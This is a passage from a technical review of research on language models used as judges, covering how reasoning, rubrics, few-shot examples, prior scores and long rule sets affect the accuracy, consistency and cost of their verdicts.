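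In pairwise judging, the small models needed the reasoning, and without it Prometheus 2 did no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two answers is harder for a judge, so for a weak model the benefit of reasoning outweighs the lost information. They also had the judge score both answers in one reply instead of naming the better one. With this method and no written reasoning, the three small models reached 71% to 77%, higher than when they reasoned and then chose directly. Scoring each answer may serve as a short reasoning step.

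A developer can get both reasoning and a spread of scores by running the judge several times and averaging the scores, since each run produces new reasoning. This takes more compute than reading the probabilities once.

### What reasoning adds to a good rubric

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how reasoning interacts with the rest of the prompt. They had GPT-4o score answers from BiGGen Bench from 1 to 5. Each item in the benchmark has a hand-written rubric and a reference answer. They removed the rubric, the reference answer or both, and compared having the judge score directly with having it write feedback first. They also compared a single score, produced with sampling off, with the average of five sampled scores. The table shows the correlation with human scores.

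| Prompt includes | Direct, one score | Reasoning, one score | Direct, average of five | Reasoning, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Rubric only | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.507 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.378 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Reasoning made almost no difference when the prompt included a rubric. It helped only when the rubric was missing, and then it made up for only part of the loss. This is plausibly because a judge without a rubric uses its reasoning to work out what a good answer should contain, which a rubric would already specify.

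With the full prompt, averaging five scores raised the correlation by about 0.03, whether or not the judge reasoned. The average of five direct scores therefore had a higher correlation (0.664) than one reasoned score (0.635). Each direct score also needs only a few output tokens, although the judge may have to read the prompt five times. Yamauchi and colleagues recommend averaging direct scores.

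Direct scoring did less well on repeatability. On EvalBiasBench, whose wrong answers are designed to exploit known biases, removing the reference answer lowered the self-agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of direct scores from 0.855 to 0.647. With reasoning, self-agreement stayed at 0.869. A developer without reference answers should check repeatability before dropping the reasoning. The comparison used only GPT-4o, so it provides little evidence about weaker judges.

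### Longer instructions and second reviews

Some prompts also tell the judge how to reason. Biskupski and Kleber compared a basic prompt, one with detailed criteria, and a chain-of-thought prompt that guided the judge through the judgment. The 534 test items covered eight topics, including harmful behavior, personal information and truthfulness. One human annotator had labeled each item yes or no. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are bad with the share of bad items that the judge flags.

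All three prompts required an explanation before the verdict, so the study tested whether more guidance helps a judge that is already explaining itself, a different question from Wang and colleagues'.

Which prompt worked best depended mostly on the size of the model. Models with at least 32 billion parameters did best with the more complex prompts, especially the chain-of-thought prompt, with which GPT-4o reached the highest score of all (0.96). Most smaller models did better with the basic prompt or the detailed criteria, as did GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Qwen2.5 14B, though smaller, benefited from the guidance.

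The longer prompt also caused formatting errors. On the items about jailbreaks (attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules), open models with up to 32 billion parameters returned a readable verdict only 74% to 85% of the time with the chain-of-thought prompt. A developer who ignored the unreadable replies could easily overestimate how well such a judge works.

Another way to add reasoning is to have the same model review its first explanation and verdict in a second call. Biskupski and Kleber tried this with six models, and it made nearly every combination of model and prompt worse. Scores fell the most for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and by about 0.01 each for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The review gives the judge no new information, so it can spoil a correct verdict as easily as it can fix a wrong one. It also doubles the number of calls, which makes it a poor use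 of money.

The study appeared in March 2026, but its models date from 2024 and early 2025. The main comparison excludes OpenAI's reasoning models because content filters blocked many of the harmful items. Small models have improved a great deal, so the threshold of 32 billion parameters may not apply to newer models.

### Explained and direct verdicts

Besides making a judge more accurate, an explanation might also stop it from contradicting itself. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using 13 judges and 650 questions. Each question had six answers, which made 15 pairs, and every judge saw each pair in both orders. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the differences were much smaller.

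The researchers defined two measures, both of which are better when lower:

- Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the position flip rate under another name. If the verdicts in the two orders do not match on 3 of 15 pairs, IPI is 0.20.
- Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts, out of 30, that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. It also catches circular preferences, which violate transitivity.

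TOV adds little information beyond IPI. Each mismatched pair needs at least one change, so TOV can't be lower than 15 times IPI, and for most judges it was only slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an IPI of 0.072 on the easy set, so its TOV had to be at least 1.08, and it was 1.09. Nearly all of the contradictions came from the order of the answers or from random variation rather than from circular preferences.

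In the main experiment, the judges were prompted to give an explanation before the verdict, and in a follow-up they were prompted to give only the verdict. The table shows IPI for six of the judges.

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, direct | Hard, explained | Hard, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.152 | 0.436 | 0.447 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
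| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |

Without an explanation, ten of the 13 judges contradicted themselves more often on the easy set, but only seven did on the hard set. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models depend on the explanation, while some of the strongest do as well or better without it. Several results fit this conclusion, including large losses for Qwen3 30B, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku on the hard set.

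The pattern has exceptions. GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, became more consistent without an explanation, and the small Qwen3 4B barely changed. The three judges that gained most from direct verdicts on the hard set (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini) were all among the five least consistent when they gave explanations. Model strength alone does not predict which judges need to explain their verdicts, so a developer has to test each judge both ways.

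DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they reply regardless of the prompt, so the direct prompt probably removed only the visible explanation. That may be why their results changed so little.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether a judge's scores for two answers agreed with its own pairwise choice. Asking for a verdict without an explanation first lowered this agreement for nine of the 13 judges on the easy set but raised it for nine on the hard set. On the hard set, DeepSeek-V3's agreement rose from 0.202 to 0.298, while Qwen3 30B's fell from 0.288 to 0.178. All four figures are low, and writing an explanation did not give the judges a stable standard to apply.

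### Switching built-in reasoning on and off

Models with a switchable reasoning mode allow a cleaner experiment, because the mode can change while the model and prompt stay the same. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* did this with three small Qwen3 models, which judged every pair in RewardBench in both orders. The table shows accuracy in each of the benchmark's four categories, first with reasoning off and then on.

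| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning (mathematics and code) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0% | 44.5 → 46.6% | 47.8 → 48.1% | 51.5 → 70.3% | 10.1 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0% | 46.6 → 60.1% | 71.6 → 71.7% | 65.8 → 86.9% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1 → 96.1% | 60.1 → 78.8% | 84.2 → 87.7% | 77.1 → 96.1% | 10.5 points |

Reasoning raised the two larger models' scores most on mathematics and code, though the margin was narrow for the 4B model. It raised the 0.6B model's scores by about 19 points each on ordinary chat and mathematics, but by only two on Chat Hard, a set of subtle comparisons. These results contradict the paper's statement that Chat Hard always gained the most. Even with reasoning, the 0.6B model stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety, which suggests that a judge needs some basic ability before reasoning can help.

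Safety was the main exception for the larger models. With the 4B model, a detailed safety rubric without reasoning reached 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for reasoning without the rubric. Whether an answer is safe depends on someone's policy, and a judge can't work out that policy without seeing it. Developers can also use the rubric and reasoning together.

Reasoning also made the 4B model's verdicts more stable. The researchers swapped the order of the answers, added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them, attached names or identities to the assistants, inserted irrelevant sentences, and padded the worse answer. Averaged over six tests of this kind, the share of stable verdicts rose from 85% to 91%. Nearly all of the improvement in the swap test came from the harder categories. On mathematics and code, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap rose from 76.4% to 96.4%,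 while on ordinary chat it remained at 95.3%.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares newer models with and without built-in reasoning. The study is mainly about decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing any text. For comparison, Subramanian also ran GPT-5.6 with reasoning effort at "none" and at "medium", and the small open model Qwen3.5 4B with reasoning off and on. The visible reply contained only a verdict or score, in some tests with a probability, so any difference between the settings comes from the built-in reasoning.

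| Test | GPT-5.6, off | GPT-5.6, medium | Qwen3.5 4B, off | Qwen3.5 4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (which answer is correct) | 84.4% | 93.1% | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar (which answer follows the instructions) | 87.8% | 89.6% | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| RewardBench 2 (best of four answers) | 82.7% | 87.8% | 72.3% | 85.0% |
| PPE (top-scored of 16 answers is correct) | 74.4% | 91.2% | not tested | not tested |
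| HelpSteer2 (correlation with human helpfulness ratings) | 0.431 | 0.432 | not tested | not tested |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.6 most on PPE, where the judge scored each answer alone and so could not compare two answers to spot an error. The gain on LLMBar was small enough to be due to chance. Reasoning made no difference on HelpSteer2, where the judge rated how helpful an answer was overall.

GPT-5.6 was also less sensitive to the order of the answers when it reasoned first. Swapping the answers changed 9.7% of its JudgeBench verdicts without reasoning and 1.4% with reasoning. This is probably because position affects a judge most when it is guessing, and a judge that has worked out the correct answer has little need to guess.

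The results for Qwen3.5 4B are rougher, because the run with reasoning used only one order of the answers. The software also stopped the reasoning at 4,000 tokens and forced a verdict, which happened on 63% of JudgeBench pairs. The forced verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the others, so cutting the reasoning short did less harm than one might expect. A judge that returns no verdict when it reaches its limit is a much bigger problem.

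### What built-in reasoning costs

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* measured how much arithmetic the computer performs with each technique. For the 4B model, reasoning increased this amount by a factor of 1.8. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt increased it by a factor of 8.2 but raised accuracy by less than half as much as reasoning did.

This understates what reasoning costs a developer who pays by the token, because services charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. At the prices Subramanian assumed for GPT-5.6, $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, adding 1,000 tokens of reasoning to a judge that reads 1,000 tokens roughly doubles the arithmetic but multiplies the cost by about seven. Reasoning also makes the judge slower. On a laptop, Qwen3.5 4B took a median of 117 seconds per verdict with reasoning on.

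When a developer needs to judge many answers to the same question, they can pay for the reasoning once. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 solve each problem with reasoning on and write a short reference answer, then asked a decision model whether each candidate's final answer matched it. On JudgeBench, the reference answer raised the accuracy of the decision model Jev 1.14 from 82.3% to 91.4%, close to GPT-5.6 with reasoning. When choosing the best of 16 answers on PPE, Jev with a reference did about as well as GPT-5.6 with reasoning (90.8% and 91.2%) but cost $0.0051 per question instead of $0.0827.

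Using a reference answer works only when the question has one right answer. On RewardBench 2, where many questions do not have a single right answer, the reference lowered Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%.

Another way to save money is to reserve reasoning for difficult items. Subramanian had Jev judge every item and sent only those with low-confidence verdicts to Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning on. On LLMBar, sending 10% of the items to Opus gave 90.7% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for Opus alone. On JudgeBench, it took 60% of the items to reach 92.3%, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone. On RewardBench 2, the confidence threshold chosen on a small development sample sent nothing to Opus. A developer therefore needs a few hundred labeled items from the actual task to set the threshold.

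### Checkable questions and matters of taste

The usual account is that reasoning helps when a judge can check something step by step, such as a calculation, a program or a fact, but does little when the judge is rating taste or an overall impression. People don't work through a series of steps to rate how helpful an answer feels, and a judge that looks for reasons may give too much weight to whatever is easiest to put into words.

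The results with built-in reasoning support this fairly well. GPT-5.6 gained 8.7 points on JudgeBench and 16.8 on PPE, but nothing on helpfulness ratings. Noise in the human ratings apparently still left some room for improvement, because six decision models, which do no written reasoning, had higher correlations with the same ratings, up to 0.498. The evidence is limited, since the test covered only 300 responses and the confidence intervals overlap.

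Feng and colleagues collected direct verdicts on questions in five categories, which allows another check. For each category, the table counts how many of the 13 judges contradicted themselves more often (had a higher IPI) when they gave no explanation.

| Category | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12 | 4 |
| Safety | 10 | 9 |
| Factuality | 7 | 9 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 7 | 8 |
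| Precise instruction following | 6 | 6 |

On the easy set, mathematics stands out as the account predicts. Even DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, which were more consistent overall without explanations, were more consistent with them on mathematics. On the hard set, the result for mathematics reverses. One possible reason is that a single capable model wrote all six answers, so many of them may have been equally correct. A judge that calls every pair a tie has a perfect IPI of 0, whereas a judge that writes an explanation may find a new minor difference each time. If so, the reversal reflects a limit of the measure more than a failure of reasoning.

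The results from Wang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the account. In pointwise judging with expected scores, removing the written explanation improved accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics and code questions for all four judges. GPT-4o gained one point, Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.7, and Prometheus 2 gained 16.3. Reasoning should help most on these questions, and Qwen3 models gained about 20 points on them when their built-in reasoning was switched on.

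The difference probably comes from the reasoning itself. Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation, and a small model from 2024 that writes a few sentences about a proof has not checked it. Qwen3.5 4B was trained with rewards for working problems through, and it wrote a median of 3,319 tokens before its verdict. Reasoning seems to help only when the question can be checked and the judge is able to check it.

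Reasoning can also leave large biases in place. Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning on, changed roughly 30% of its verdicts when Subramanian tested it on answers with fake citations. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone reversed more than half of its verdicts. Reasoning may have reduced these effects, but the study did not run Opus with reasoning off for comparison.

### Which results apply to current judges

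Several of these findings come from tests on particular models. Chiang and Lee's work showed the advantage of explanations over bare numbers with GPT-3.5. The finding that a full rubric makes reasoning unnecessary and the advice to average five direct scores both come from tests on GPT-4o. The losses from written reasoning in pointwise judging occurred almost entirely in models with seven or eight billion parameters and without built-in reasoning.

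There is better evidence that built-in reasoning helps on checkable questions, because the benefit appears in both the Qwen3 models of 2025 and two models from 2026. The gain on JudgeBench was much larger for Qwen3.5 4B than for GPT-5.6, partly because GPT-5.6 was already right on 84% of pairs without reasoning. As models improve, reasoning will have fewer errors to correct on benchmarks like this one, although harder questions may make the gain larger again.

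A chain-of-thought instruction seems to help little when the judge already reasons. In the 2026 tests by Omar and colleagues, the instruction slightly lowered the overall pass rate, but many of the judges were small open models, so the result is only indirect evidence about the strongest models. A developer may still want a short explanation so that people can review the verdicts, and it should come before the score.

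Reasoning models should show the same narrowing of score probabilities, because they too reach a conclusion before they write the score. If a service returns token probabilities for such a model, a probability near 1 for a score of 4 may only mean that this run ended in a 4. Running the judge several times is a safer way to measure its uncertainty.

How much a judge should reason is less clear than whether it should reason at all. Feng and colleagues found that the open model gpt-oss-120b became only slightly more consistent as its reasoning effort rose from low to high, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found no clear difference between low and medium effort. Some of the newest models no longer have an option to turn reasoning off, so a developer can start with the lowest effort available, compare it with a higher one on the same labeled items, and keep the higher setting only if the extra correct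 verdicts are worth the added cost.

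## Giving the judge examples and detailed rules

The graded example in the library chatbot's prompt, a wrong closing time with a score of 1, does little more than show the judge what a graded item looks like. An answer with one small mistake would be more useful, because the rubric separates a wrong main fact from a wrong detail without defining either, and the example would show the judge which of the two applies in one case. Examples can also introduce a criterion that the judge could not otherwise apply, such as a library policy that the chatbot must never quote a fine without linking to the fee table.

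Most of the research is about the second use, showing the judge where the pass mark lies. Moving the pass mark can change a judge's results a lot without making the judge more accurate.

### The same accuracy with different errors

Suppose experts pass 70 of 100 chatbot answers and fail 30. A developer runs the judge without examples, then adds four examples, including two in which an answer fails for a small mistake.

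| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| False passes (bad answers passed) | 12 | 4 |
| False failures (good answers failed) | 4 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Bad answers caught | 18 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Answers passed | 78 | 62 |

The examples left the judge's accuracy unchanged and raised kappa only from 0.59 to 0.65, but they lowered the pass rate by 16 points. Anyone comparing the new pass rate with last month's would think the chatbot had got worse.

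Which version is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false pass does five times as much harm as a false failure, the examples cut the total harm from 64 units to 32. If a false failure does five times as much harm as a false pass, the examples double the total harm. A developer who adds examples should therefore count both kinds of error before and after.

### Four examples on human-rights questions

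In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether chatbot answers were in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two experts had labeled the answers, and they agreed closely on a shared sample (weighted kappa 0.80). The judges, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Fanar (a Qatari model), gave a label and a rating without writing any reasoning.

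The researchers first ran a prompt that named the relevant principles, then added four examples to it, two acceptable answers and two violations. Each pair had one clear and one borderline case, and the labels alternated. In the table, a false pass is a violation that the judge missed. Weighted F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is.

| Judge | Weighted F1 | False passes | False failures | d′ |
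|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.890 → 0.898 | 112 → 129 | 252 → 215 | 2.49 → 2.50 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.885 → 0.881 | 229 → 258 | 153 → 135 | 2.30 → 2.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.883 → 0.895 | 198 → 206 | 195 → 145 | 2.28 → 2.41 |
| Fanar | 0.816 → 0.862 | 318 → 224 | 16 → 48 | 1.72 → 1.81 |

The first three judges graded about 3,356 answers each. Fanar graded about 2,200, because its safety filter rejected many of the others.

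Examples barely changed the F1 scores of the first three judges but clearly raised Fanar's. Raad and colleagues think that the examples mainly changed how strict the judges were. Their published counts allow a check, using a measure from signal detection theory:

```
d′ = z(share of violations caught) − z(share of good answers failed)
```

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If a judge only becomes stricter, it catches more violations but also fails more good answers, and d′ stays the same if the judge's underlying scores are roughly normal. Getting better at telling violations from good answers raises d′.

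With examples, Fanar caught 45% of violations, up from 26%, but its d′ hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from a stricter pass mark. The other three judges became slightly more lenient, with more false passes and fewer false failures. Gemini's errors had been almost evenly split between the two types, but with examples it made more false passes than false failures.

The judges still applied different standards when given examples. The experts had labeled another 711 answers as only partly aligned with the Declaration, and the judges had to pass or fail these too. Without examples, the share passed ranged from 38% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Fanar. With examples, it ranged from 41% to 76%, and the judges stayed in the same order from strictest to most lenient.

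### Examples for judges that cannot do the task

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared the judgments of 12 open models with expert ratings of counterspeech, meaning replies that argue against hateful posts. The models judged each reply's relevance, coherence and aggressiveness, and whether someone could use it without editing it. They had 7 to 141 billion parameters, and none was newer than early 2025.

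The pointwise prompt included one example for each score on the scale, and the pairwise prompt included one example each of a win for A, a win for B and a tie. The table shows the average kappa with the experts.

| Task | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Score one reply | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Compare two replies to the same post | 0.073 | 0.054 |
| Compare replies to different posts | 0.024 | 0.019 |

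Only the drop in the middle row was statistically significant. With examples, some judges' results rose and others fell. Mixtral 8×7B's result fell from 0.207 to 0.074 when it compared the coherence of replies to the same post. Llama 3.3 70B's result rose from 0.002 to 0.099 when it scored the coherence of single replies. The best pointwise result was only 0.191, from Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence with examples.

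Four of the 12 models gave every reply the lowest score in nearly all of their pointwise tests, even when the prompt included an example of each higher score. The examples may have made this worse because they were machine-written, while the test items were written by people.

Examples may mostly change how strict a judge is, which would explain the contrast with UDHRBench. Fanar could already tell violations from acceptable answers fairly well but was too lenient, so making it stricter helped. A judge that can barely tell good counterspeech from bad gains little from being made stricter or more lenient. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and example sets. Results were also mixed in the alternative annotator tests, where Omar and colleagues found that examples helped Gemini 3.1 Pro but hurt GPT-5.6 Luna.

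### How many examples, and which ones

Adding examples to the prompt made the earliest judges more stable. In the 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues, examples raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped from 65.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4 and from 23.8% to 63.7% for Claude-v1. GPT-4's agreement with people stayed about the same. GPT-3.5 became a little more stable, but its bias shifted from the first answer to the second. Without examples, it favored the first answer on 50.0% of pairs and the second on 1.2%. With examples, it favored the first on 16.2% and the second on 28.7%.

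Giving judges a few examples has had very uneven effects on their agreement with people. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), giving ChatGPT a low-scoring and a high-scoring example raised its correlation with a human rater from 0.36 to 0.65 on one essay task and from 0.28 to 0.50 on another. A single example lowered Llama's correlation on the first task from 0.79 to 0.69 and raised it slightly on the second. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) reports that one example per label, chosen from items on which people agreed, barely improved most judges. The main exception was Claude 3 Sonnet, whose agreement with people on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. Such low initial agreement suggests the model had been using the scale quite differently from the raters.

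More recently, Omar and colleagues found that adding examples could help, but the effect depended on the dataset. A developer can start with three to five examples and add more only if results on labeled items improve.

Researchers have chosen examples in several ways:

- **At random.** This is simple and tends to reflect the real mix of items, but a small sample can easily be unrepresentative.
- **By type.** *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge of short stories whose developers set aside 20% of their human-rated stories, grouped these by their pattern of scores, and picked representative examples. They kept the other 80% for validation.
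- **From similar items.** *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), on judging whether documents are relevant to a search query, cites earlier advice to take many examples from the same query. This is impractical with a large number of queries, because people would have to label documents for each one.
- **From past mistakes.** *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey, describes a method called ALLURE that keeps adding cases in which the judge was badly wrong.

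The last method can easily skew the balance of labels in the examples. If a judge's past mistakes were mostly false passes, most of the corrected examples will be failures, and the judge may become too strict.

Results from a single random draw of examples are also weak evidence for or against using examples. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested a system that answered questions about videos, with a second model judging the answers. With one example in the prompt, the measured pass rate ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five random draws. The answering model also saw the example, so not all of that variation came from the judge. Ahmad et al. recommend using at least four draws and reporting the average and the spread.

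### The balance of passes and failures

Ahmad and colleagues' main experiment isolates the judge better, because they gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 200 answers each time and changed only its four examples. Two people labeled every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. Under the final labels, 56.5% of the answers passed. The table shows the results on NExT-QA, one of two video datasets.

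| Examples (pass : fail) | Answers passed | False passes | False failures | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 63 |
| 2 : 2, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 82 |
| 2 : 2, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 69 |
| 3 : 1 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 73 |

The 3:1 set inflated the pass rate by nearly 30 points, but much as in the invented example, the total number of errors doesn't show that anything is wrong. On the second dataset, the set produced 52 false passes and 13 false failures, so the pass rate was about 20 points too high.

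Giving the judge three failing examples and one passing example did not make it too strict on either dataset. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward passing answers, so examples could push it further that way more easily than they could make it strict. Their figures do not show this lean, since with balanced examples the judge passed slightly fewer answers than human labelers did in three of four cases.

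The evidence that the effect works in only one direction is also weak. Each skew was tested with a single set of examples, the 3:1 set contained a different mix of question types, and the judge was one small model from 2024. In UDHRBench, two examples of each label made Fanar stricter and the other three judges more lenient, so balanced examples can still shift a judge. Balancing the labels is a sensible default, but developers still have to count the judge's errors.

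### Order and written reasons

Early language models tended to repeat the label of the last example, which is called *recency bias*. *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) describes this bias and a tendency to favor the most common label among the examples. According to *Order Matters* (2025), reordering the same examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Most of this work concerns ordinary classification with older models, and the effect on current judges may be much smaller.

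*Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs* (2023) found that the last of 15 examples had the most influence when a model labeled policy documents. Its remedy was to run the model several times with the examples in different random orders and take the majority label. This multiplies the cost, so a developer should first test a labeled sample with the examples in reverse order and check whether the verdicts change more than they do when the same prompt is rerun unchanged.

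An example can also include the reason for its score. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, had GPT-4o score 200 answers to school mathematics problems with up to 128 examples in the prompt. Its scores became more repeatable as they added examples with scores and reasons, but adding examples without reasons had almost no effect.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the examples without reasons also had no scores, only a question and an answer. A model also wrote the reasons, and the study had no human labels, so we can't tell whether the scores became more accurate. A wrong reason could teach the judge to repeat a mistake on many items, so a person should check any model-written reasons before they go into the prompt.

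### Earlier scores in the prompt

Some systems send a rejected answer back for revision and then judge it again with the previous score still in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured how far that previous score pulls the new score toward it, an effect known as *anchoring*. Eight judges each scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, pieces of creative writing and factual answers, with five of each.

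In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it was always below the pass mark and unrelated to the text. A third condition mentioned only the revision. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, condition and temperature (0, 0.5, 1 and 2), or 192,000 in total.

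| Judge | Average change in score | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, though it was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. Temperature made little difference. Scores for code reviews changed least, by 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

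The researchers suggest that the presence of a previous score matters more than its value. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave a lower score than it did without a previous score, and the result was about the same whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary task, its new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the previous score, so the value can matter too.

Neither of two added instructions reliably solved the problem. On the summary task, the previous score lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 with the basic prompt, by 0.63 when the prompt required step-by-step analysis, and by 0.46 when it warned the judge to disregard earlier scores. The warning worked better in a test on commercial messages with three possible labels, where a wrong earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 points without the warning but had no effect on average with it.

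The study gave judges a previous score for the text being judged and did not test graded examples, so these results do not show that low-scoring examples lower a judge's scores. A judge could reasonably treat a previous score as evidence about the text, whereas an example's score is for a different item. The study also did not test previous scores above the pass mark. The rubric experiments by Li, Dou and colleagues provide closer evidence, because some judges in them gave answers a score similar to that of the reference answer in the prompt.

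The study supports leaving earlier verdicts on an item out of the prompt when the judge evaluates it again. To check whether the scores in the examples also act as anchors, the developer can run the judge with two sets of examples that have similar content but different average scores.

### When the rule set gets long

Instead of giving examples, a developer can write more rules. Liao and colleagues studied how this affects a judge's verdicts, using 500 chatbot conversations and a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec with 57 rules. The six judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemma 4 31B, Olmo 3 32B and Muse Glimmer 30B. Each judge checked every rule in a separate call and also gave one verdict on the whole set. The researchers ran each call five times.

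They counted a conversation as inconsistent when the verdict on the whole set did not match the verdict implied by the separate checks:

```
verdict on the set ≠ max(verdicts on the separate rules)
with violation = 1, unsure = 0.5, no violation = 0
```

When judges checked two randomly chosen rules, their verdicts were inconsistent on 10% to 30% of conversations, depending on the judge. With all 57 rules, they were inconsistent on 40% to 80%. In one conversation, a chatbot told a user who felt "buzzed" to take over driving from someone drunker. GPT-OSS 120B found a violation when it checked only the rule against encouraging illicit behavior, but not when it checked all 57 together.

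Part of the increase comes from running more checks, since each one can raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of single-rule checks and these errors are independent, there is a 4% chance of at least one false alarm in two checks and a 68% chance in 57. A verdict on the whole set could then be right even though it contradicts the separate checks. The conversations had no human labels, so the study can't show which verdict was correct.

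False alarms do not explain everything, though. Liao and colleagues also compared judges' verdicts on each rule when it was checked alone and when it was checked as part of the full set. Depending on the judge, verdicts differed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and in almost all of these cases the judge was more lenient when checking the full set. Many of the largest differences were on style rules, such as being concise or warm, but some were on serious rules, including one about preventing imminent harm.

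Liao and colleagues tried to reduce this inconsistency by making the judge give, in a single reply, a verdict on each rule in JSON and then an overall verdict. Compared with simpler prompts, this reduced inconsistency for Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna but increased it for Muse Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5. The overall verdicts almost always matched the rule verdicts in the same reply, so the inconsistency came mostly from judges reaching different verdicts on individual rules than they did in separate calls.

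Two other approaches worked better for Gemma. Training it to match its own separate checks lowered inconsistency on new conversations from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules also helped, and it is an option for the many developers who can't train a model. An automated process produced two revised sets that stated which rules took priority and when exceptions applied. With these sets, 18% and 21% of new conversations changed from inconsistent to consistent, while only 4% changed the other way.

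Checking all 57 rules separately takes 57 calls per item, which is rarely worth it for rules about tone. A developer can give a separate call to each of the few rules whose violations are serious, and group the rest. Each separate check needs its own test on acceptable answers, because a check that wrongly fails 2% of them will reject about 200 in every 10,000.

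## How much the prompt matters compared with the choice of model

Many studies can't show whether a developer's time is better spent rewriting a judge's prompt or trying other models, because they vary only one or change both at once. Vaugrante and Hagendorff instead ran every combination of the choices below on the same items.

| | Sentiment and toxicity ratings | Correctness judgments |
|---|---|---|
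| Items | 501 sentences for sentiment, 521 for toxicity | 600 answers to very difficult exam questions |
| Prompts | Base, short and long | Base, short and long |
| Scales | 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, 0 to 100 | Correct or incorrect |
| Reasoning effort | Not varied | Low, medium |
| Models | Ten reasoning models | The same ten |
| Combinations | 120 for each task | 60 |
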